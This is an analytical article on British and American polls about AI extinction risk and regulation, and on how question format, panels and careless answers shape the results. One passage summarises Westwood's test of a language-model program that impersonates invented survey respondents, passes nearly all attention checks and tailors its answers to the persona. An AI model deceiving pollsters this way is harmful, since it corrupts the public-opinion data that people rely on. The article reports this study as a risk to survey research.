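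Support for regulation depends heavily on which drawback the question mentions. In an April 2026 Opinium poll for King's College London, 66% favoured close regulation of AI firms "even if it slows down" development and innovation. That is close to the 69% who wanted more regulation in the LBC poll, whose published results mention no drawback. The questions and dates differ, but these polls give no sign that support collapses when a question mentions slower development.

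For many respondents, however, slower development may not have been a drawback. In the same survey, 57% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates, which is a good reason to welcome a delay. A harder test would be to ask about delaying something people want, such as shorter hospital waiting lists or higher wages.

The Center for Data Innovation's question came closer to this. It made people choose between responsible development and speed, and gave a reason for speed, which was to keep the UK at the frontier. Opinion split 43% to 39%, and ITIF found a similar division across demographic and political groups. The lead is small enough to need checking. Both answers come from the same sample, so the margin of error on the gap between them is:

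1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) ÷ n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the sample size. With shares of 43% and 39% and a sample of 2,000, the margin is 4.0 points, the same as the lead. Weighting would make the margin larger, so the poll can't show that more people favoured responsibility than speed.

The different trade-offs may not be the only reason the King's poll found so much more support for regulation. Its question concerned a single proposal, which people could accept or reject, while the 2024 question asked them to choose between two attractive goals. Opinion of AI also worsened between the two polls. To isolate the effect of a trade-off, a pollster could ask half of a sample about regulation alone and the other half about the same regulation with the trade-off stated.

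The fear of falling behind other countries is also the main practical objection to a British ban. BGR's *Brits want to ban ‘smarter-than-human’ AI* (2025), an opinion column about the second ControlAI poll, called a ban futile because the rest of the world would develop the technology anyway. ControlAI's answer is an international agreement, since no country would fall behind if every country stopped.

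The 2023 poll asked about such a treaty, and ControlAI reported 60% support, the same as for preventing superhuman AI through public policy. If people had been worried about foreign competition, the treaty should have been more popular than the policy, since it would bind competitors too. Perhaps few respondents thought about competition until somebody raised it, or perhaps they doubted other countries would keep their promises.

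### Do people trust the companies or the government?

In January 2025, only 9% of people trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing regulation, according to TIME. The companies have a financial interest in regulation, so this result doesn't show that the other 91% distrust their products. In the 2023 poll, around four in five Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters had little or no trust in technology chief executives to make decisions about AI in the public interest.

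YouGov found in October 2026 that 59% of respondents had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, TechRadar reported. But YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* describes tobacco and gambling firms as far more unpopular. Tobacco is legal and heavily regulated in Britain, so widespread dislike of an industry doesn't necessarily mean that people want to abolish it.

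Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* reports that 80% did not trust the government to manage AI, yet 85% wanted stronger government action. YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults for the report in December 2025. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, at least 65% gave both answers.

Those answers need not conflict, because someone can think ministers have handled AI badly and still want them to do more about it. People may also want somebody other than ministers to enforce the rules. TechRound reported that, in polling for the Ada Lovelace Institute, 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers and 84% feared that the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. In NatCen's 2024 survey for the same institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

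### How campaigners and politicians use the polls

Before the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, several organisations published polls that supported their own view of what it should achieve. The government's survey showed support for safety testing, which was on its agenda. ControlAI released its results a week before the summit and called for limits on superhuman AI. Luminate argued that its results showed a wide gap between the public's worries about AI's immediate effects and the summit's focus on future systems. PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit* describes a Savanta poll in which a majority thought it important that the UK was hosting the summit, but more than half thought large technology firms had too much influence over AI policy. All four sets of results could be accurate, because each sponsor asked about a different part of the subject.

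Campaigners can drop qualifications when they repeat poll figures. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) wrote in a newsletter that 74% of respondents to ControlAI's first poll thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities. ControlAI had reported 74% for preventing AI from quickly exceeding them, and 60% for preventing AI from exceeding them at all. PauseAI kept the word "quickly" but changed the 60% who supported a treaty to "over 60%".

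PauseAI also lists a Public First finding that UK citizens think there is a 9% probability of human extinction from AI. The median answer in Public First's March 2023 poll was about 1%. The 9% may be a mean, which a minority of high answers can raise well above the typical answer. For example, if 80 people in 100 said 1% and the other 20 said 41%, the mean would be 9%.

ControlAI shared its second poll with TIME in February 2025, just before world leaders met in Paris to discuss AI. BGR reported that a statement by 16 British lawmakers from both main parties accompanied the results. The lawmakers asked the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. In December, Parker (2025) used research by the Ada Lovelace Institute and others to argue in *Great (public) expectations* that ministers had moved away from this promise, which Labour had made in its 2024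 manifesto.

The Tony Blair Institute and Parker, who both support faster adoption, treat regulation as a way to make people more willing to use AI, whereas ControlAI wants regulation to prevent one kind of AI from existing. The institute argued that the poll by Gilbert and Zandermann showed the government's plans for growth depended on winning people's trust, but that the government should not pause those plans until attitudes improved. It also called on the government to fill gaps in existing legislation, according to MLex's *Twice as many in UK see AI as economic risk* (2025). Parker argued that proof of safety would build the confidence needed for wider use.

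ControlAI later drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's 60% figures are only a rough guide to support for this bill, because YouGov asked respondents about "smarter-than-human" AI. The bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A system could be smarter than any person without meeting that definition.

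The September debate also showed a difference between ControlAI and much of the public. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's Andrea Miotti argued that slowing down would not reduce the danger. In the LBC poll, twice as many people chose a pause as chose a complete stop. Some who chose a pause may still support Miotti's ban, since he wants other AI development to continue and the poll's "stop" option covered all of the most powerful systems.

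More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's next Commons debate is due on 13 November. It has little chance of becoming law without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

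## How far can the answers be trusted?

Polls in Britain from 2023 to 2026 put the share of people who connect AI with the end of humanity at between 9% and nearly two-thirds. Much of this variation comes from differences in what respondents had to do to be counted.

| Format | Poll | A person counts if they... | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | Elsey and Moss, summer 2024 | type AI or robots as one of three causes of extinction | 9% |
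| List, up to three choices | YouGov, May–June 2023 | tick "robots/artificial intelligence" | 17% |
| First thought | YouGov, May and autumn 2023 | think of risks to human survival before anything else about AI | 17% to 18% |
| Question about AI and AI agents | Censuswide, reported October 2026 | call AI a "threat to humanity" | 19% |
| Graded direct scale | Public First for Politico, September 2026 | rate the risk of AI destroying humanity as "moderate" or higher | 55% to 65% across six countries |

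### How much does the format explain?

A pollster could isolate the effect of question format by asking the same people several kinds of question on the same day, or by giving each kind to a random part of one sample. No British pollster appears to have done this for AI and extinction. Rethink Priorities came close in its American survey of April 2023. In a single sample, 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% thought it was at least moderately likely within fifty years. Because these figures came from the same survey, date and sample can't explain the differences between them.

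Experts' answers also vary with the format, so a gap between two formats doesn't by itself show that the public is confused. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of AI researchers mentioned an existential threat when asked in an open question what worried them most about AI. But when a 2023 survey asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent, the median answer was 5%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came eighth of 24 risks when experts picked their top three concerns, but twentieth when specialists rated how severe each risk was.

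The British polls can't show how much the question format affected the answers, because they also differed in other ways. The open question produced 9% and the list 17%, but YouGov used its list the day after the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction, and Elsey and Moss ran their survey 14 months later on a different panel. By August 2025, the British figure on YouGov's list had fallen to between 9% and 16%, the range across the nine countries in YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*. If it was near 9%, the difference in date alone could explain the gap, but if it was near 16%, most of the gap must come from the format, the panel or the open question's 100-year limit.

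The date explains much less of the difference between Censuswide's 19% and Politico's figure, since both polls came out in autumn 2026. Politico's answer scale may explain part of it. The Russian news report *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* (72news.ru) gives the lower American answers as "very small risk" (15%) and no threat (7%). Three of the five ratings therefore counted towards the headline figure, and people who thought the risk was fairly small had no option between "moderate" and "very small".

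The same article shows the danger of relying on press reports. It says that 50.8% of Britons see "such risks" from AI, but that figure is almost certainly the share who wanted to pause AI development, because the article's American figure, 47.7%, matches the 48% that The Blaze reports as supporting a pause.

### Opinions made up on the spot

People often answer questions about things they have never considered, using whatever comes to mind. Rethink Priorities warned that AI polls may collect such "pseudo-opinions".

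A YouGov poll of 1,000 adult US citizens in April 2023 shows how this can happen. Before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about particular causes, the figure was 66% for nuclear weapons, 53% for a pandemic and 46% for AI.

While 66% of respondents were concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race, only 43% were concerned about the human race ending. Anyone with the first concern should also have the second, so at least 23% gave inconsistent answers. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific scenario more believable than the general outcome it belongs to. A question that names AI also gives people a specific scenario, so they will probably report more worry than if they were asked generally about humanity's future.

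Some people may also hide what they think. Rethink Priorities asked its respondents to guess how many Americans considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13% and the mean 18%, although only 9% said they believed it themselves. Rethink Priorities could not tell whether people were readier to attribute an embarrassing belief to others than to admit to it, or had simply overestimated how many others were worried.

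### Agreeing with whatever the survey says

Some respondents agree with almost any statement, which inflates the results of polls that present only one side. In YouGov's American poll, 10% were at least somewhat concerned about all nine listed causes of extinction, including an alien invasion. Even if all of them were agreeing out of habit, 36% of respondents would still have been concerned about AI.

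Opinium's April 2026 survey for King's College London included statements for and against AI, which allows a rough check in Britain on whether people were agreeing with every statement. In the survey, 41% agreed that AI has more disadvantages than advantages, and 39% disagreed that AI is positive for humanity. If many people had been agreeing with everything, the first figure should have been well above the second. The two statements aren't exact opposites, so the comparison can't rule out a bias of several points.

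Wording can also make a statement hard to reject. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, gave UK respondents the statement "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity." Someone who thought the chance was one in a million could agree, because the statement is only about what "unchecked" development "could" do. A person could also sincerely agree with both this and the study's hopeful statement that AI will help humanity deal with existential threats.

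Questions that offer both sides avoid the problem. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences on regulation, asked whether AI "presents an opportunity or a risk to human society", with answers from 1 to 7. YouGov also offered both sides in September 2026, when it asked whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". A proper experiment would give half a sample a statement to agree with and the other half a two-sided question, but none appears to exist for AI and extinction.

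### The order of the questions

YouGov's American poll was its second that month on AI and extinction. In the first, of 20,810 adults, the extinction question followed one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics thought the earlier questions might have frightened people.

For the second poll, YouGov dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about profound risks later. It also asked first about extinction in general, let people say that extinction from AI was impossible (10% did) and asked about eight other possible causes. The result was the same, with 46% at least somewhat concerned.

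This is reassuring, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because YouGov changed several things at once and their effects may have cancelled out. Removing the frightening questions could have lowered concern, while starting with the end of the human race could have raised it. The difference between the two polls also has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the comparison could easily miss a small effect.

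### Naming the dangers first

The second poll did include a true experiment, in which YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. The last row below shows the earlier poll's result for the second version.

| What people read before answering | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks" | 61% | 19% |
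| The same, plus critics who said the risks were overstated | 60% | 20% |
| Technology leaders' call only, earlier poll | 69% | 13% |

The experiment was too small to establish YouGov's conclusion that wording seemed to have little effect. With about 333 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 7.5 points. Mentioning the leaders' fears might have made no difference, or might have raised support by as much as 11 points.

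Support for a pause was eight points lower in the second poll than in the first, although the question wording was identical. That drop is larger than the margin of error of about 5 points. It came even though people in the second poll had just answered a series of questions about human extinction, which might have been expected to increase support. One possible reason is that the technology leaders' letter was no longer fresh news.

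### "Don't know" and middle answers

Public opinion looks stronger when a poll makes the question harder to avoid. In the American part of the Politico poll, the published answers add up to 85%, so about 15% of respondents gave no rating. Excluding them would raise the share who saw at least a moderate risk from 63% to 74%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

"Don't know" also differs from a middle answer, although reports sometimes confuse the two. King's College London wrote that a quarter to a third of people chose "don't know" for each statement about AI. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026), a set of slides on the same survey, lists "neither agree nor disagree" and "don't know" separately, and the percentages suggest that most of these people chose "neither". Simperl described them as "still making up their minds", but some may have decided that AI is equally good and bad.

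The size of the middle group can change how a poll should be read. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) gave an example in *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of AI polls for GovAI that has the same title as a Public First publication. In a 2023 ONS survey, 43% of British adults thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% saw more risks and 14% saw more benefits. Reporting only the last two figures would make the public look twice as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic and leave out the largest group.

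Two American polls from early 2023 differed even more. Monmouth University found that 9% expected AI to do more good than harm, 46% expected equal amounts and 41% expected more harm. Rethink Priorities found 48%, 19% and 31% respectively. Rethink Priorities offered more grades of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way could say so. Monmouth also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities thought might bring hostile machines to mind. The samples also differed, so the results can't show how much each difference contributed.

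### Do opt-in panels give different answers?

Many AI surveys use poor samples. Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of studies from 2014 to 2023, most of them academic. Of 112 studies, 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments, 39% made some effort to match the population and only 18% used random selection. The main British polls on AI and extinction are better, since YouGov, Public First and Rethink Priorities all weighted their results.

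Survey results can mislead when respondents select themselves. In an extreme case, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject. Before the event, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. The question, slightly reworded, came from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median was 5%. The gap mainly shows that people who go to an event about AI risk are unusually worried about it. Panels that choose whom to invite reduce this problem.

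No pollster has published results for the same question about AI and extinction from an opt-in panel and a probability panel at the same time, but the two kinds of panel can be compared indirectly on AI use. In December 2025, about a fifth of the adults on Verian's randomly recruited panel used AI tools at least once a day, and two-thirds used them at all. In YouGov's nine-country survey in August 2025, which used opt-in panels, 11% to 19% of people in each country used AI daily for personal reasons, and 54% to 71% had used it for personal reasons at some point. Verian's figures also include use at work, but there is no sign that YouGov's panels are full of AI enthusiasts.

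Even if panels did include too many frequent AI users, the effect would be modest. YouGov found that 34% of daily users and 76% of people who had never used AI had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies. Suppose a panel had 10 points too many daily users and 10 points too few people who had never used AI. It would understate the unfavourable share by 0.10 × (76 − 34), or about 4 points, which is far too small to explain the gap between 19% and nearly two-thirds.

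Probability panels also miss some people. Of the people Verian invited, 24% took part. About 27% of its sample had not voted in the 2024 general election, compared with 46% of the population, so weighting counted each non-voter about 1.7 times on average. The non-voters who answered may still differ from those who didn't.

Heavy weighting can make a poll much less precise. Diffusion.Au gives a margin of error of 2.7 points for its YouGov sample of 2,911 adults, which deliberately included extra people from some groups. A simple random sample of about 1,300 would have the same margin.

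### Careless answers

Some people click at random to finish a poll quickly, and absurd answer options help pollsters estimate how many. In the January 2022 poll (YouGov, 2022), 2% chose an alien invasion as a likely cause of extinction and 7% chose AI. Random clicks should fall about equally on every option, so they can't have added more than about 2 points to AI's figure.

Questions that ask about each danger separately are more vulnerable to careless answers, because a person can say yes every time without thinking. In YouGov's American poll, 25% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that aliens would end the human race. Some of them may have been sincere, but a pollster who reports that 46% fear extinction from AI should also report the figure for aliens.

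### Can AI programs answer the surveys?

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested a program that uses a language model to complete online surveys while playing an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions pollsters use to catch careless people and simple bots. It also adjusted its answers to suit the person it was playing, getting 95.5% right on the capitals of American states as a postgraduate and 30% as someone who had not finished high school. Westwood warned that anyone could instruct such a program to distort a poll.

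The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens, and Westwood acknowledged that nobody has a precise figure. He cited a study in which 34.3% of participants in a 2024 sample from Prolific said they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions.

This matters for the 9% in the cross-format table because Elsey and Moss recruited through Prolific in the same year and asked an open question. A chatbot asked for likely causes of human extinction would probably mention AI. If 5% of respondents had copied such an answer, the share among everyone else would have been about 4%. There is no evidence that anyone did, and few people had much reason to, since typing three short phrases takes little effort.

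Five survey researchers disputed Westwood's conclusions in *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026). They argued that he had confused three things: people who get help from a chatbot, programs that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and programs that join a panel and go undetected for months. They said he had demonstrated only the second. Panel companies check members' devices, identities and past answers, and a program would have to pass all these checks repeatedly. They also objected that Westwood had not released his code, so nobody could check his results independently.

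One of the five works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their distinction is still fair, since passing attention checks is much easier than keeping up a false identity, but they offered no measurement showing that few fake respondents get through.

Fake respondents would distort small percentages the most. If 60 responses in a poll of 2,000 were fake and all expressed fear of AI, a true figure of 65% would rise to 66%, but a true figure of 9% would rise to almost 12%. Growth in the number of fakes from year to year could look like a change in public opinion. Panels recruited from random addresses are much harder to infiltrate, which is another reason to give more weight to the trend in the ONS surveys.

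### Are the answers too shallow to matter?

Some sceptics accept that people answer honestly but doubt that the answers mean much. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 American voters from May and June 2026 in which 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. These sceptics argue that people who truly expected AI to kill them and their families would treat it as an emergency.

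Jain found that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did rank it as one. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a priority (2 in 27), only slightly more than the 5% to 6% of everyone else who did (4 in 73).

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Rethink Priorities found that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested campaign messages, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group.

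A low ranking doesn't prove that a belief is insincere, since voters may think politicians can do nothing about AI. The number of choices also affects the ranking. In a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the UK, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*.

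Answers to repeated questions change in ways that meaningless answers would not. YouGov reported that between 2023 and 2026, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Random answers would not produce that difference between the groups. Comparing answers across years also cancels out any constant bias in the question.

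The Existential Risk Observatory has also repeated an open question about extinction with samples of 300 Americans. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share mentioning AI rose from about 7% in the Observatory's early research to 24%. The margin of error on the change is about 6 points, so chance can't explain the rise. But this was also an open question asked on Prolific, so more respondents asking chatbots for answers could account for part of the rise.

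People can really change their opinion without holding the new one firmly. American liberals may have picked up a new opinion from politicians and commentators they trust, and could drop it just as easily. In Britain, the 17% figure on YouGov's list in 2023 did not last, which suggests that some people were reacting to that week's news.

The apparent trend also depends on which years are compared. Ipsos has asked people in Britain whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. The share who agreed rose five points between 2022 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but fell eight points between 2023 and 2026. Both figures are correct, because opinion jumped after ChatGPT appeared. Ipsos (2026) wrote that attitudes across its 32 countries had not shifted much since.

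Repeated questions are therefore better evidence of the direction of opinion than of how many people hold a firm belief. To find out how firm the beliefs are, pollsters would have to ask the same people again and see whether their answers changed.

### What would a better survey contain?

Dreksler and colleagues found few surveys that track opinion of AI over time and few questions that researchers had tested for reliability. A better UK survey would start with a large random sample, ask the same core questions at fixed intervals, and include:

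- an open question about causes of extinction, placed first so that nothing earlier could suggest AI;
- a definition of AI, such as the one the ONS shows its respondents, followed by a separate description of superintelligence;
- a request for the percentage chance that AI will kill all humans by a stated year, with the same question about asteroids as a check on careless answers;
- a clear "don't know" option for a random half of the sample and none for the other half;
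- a question about what people have done or would give up because of the danger;
- a second interview with the same people a few months later.

The survey could also test how question wording and order affect answers by giving different versions to random groups. With 4,000 respondents in four groups, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 7.5 in YouGov's experiment on a pause.

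A survey of this kind would be expensive to set up, but the government already runs one that could include the questions. DSIT interviewed 30,698 people from randomly chosen addresses for its first annual survey, so putting the questions to one in eight respondents would produce answers from more than 3,800 people a year.
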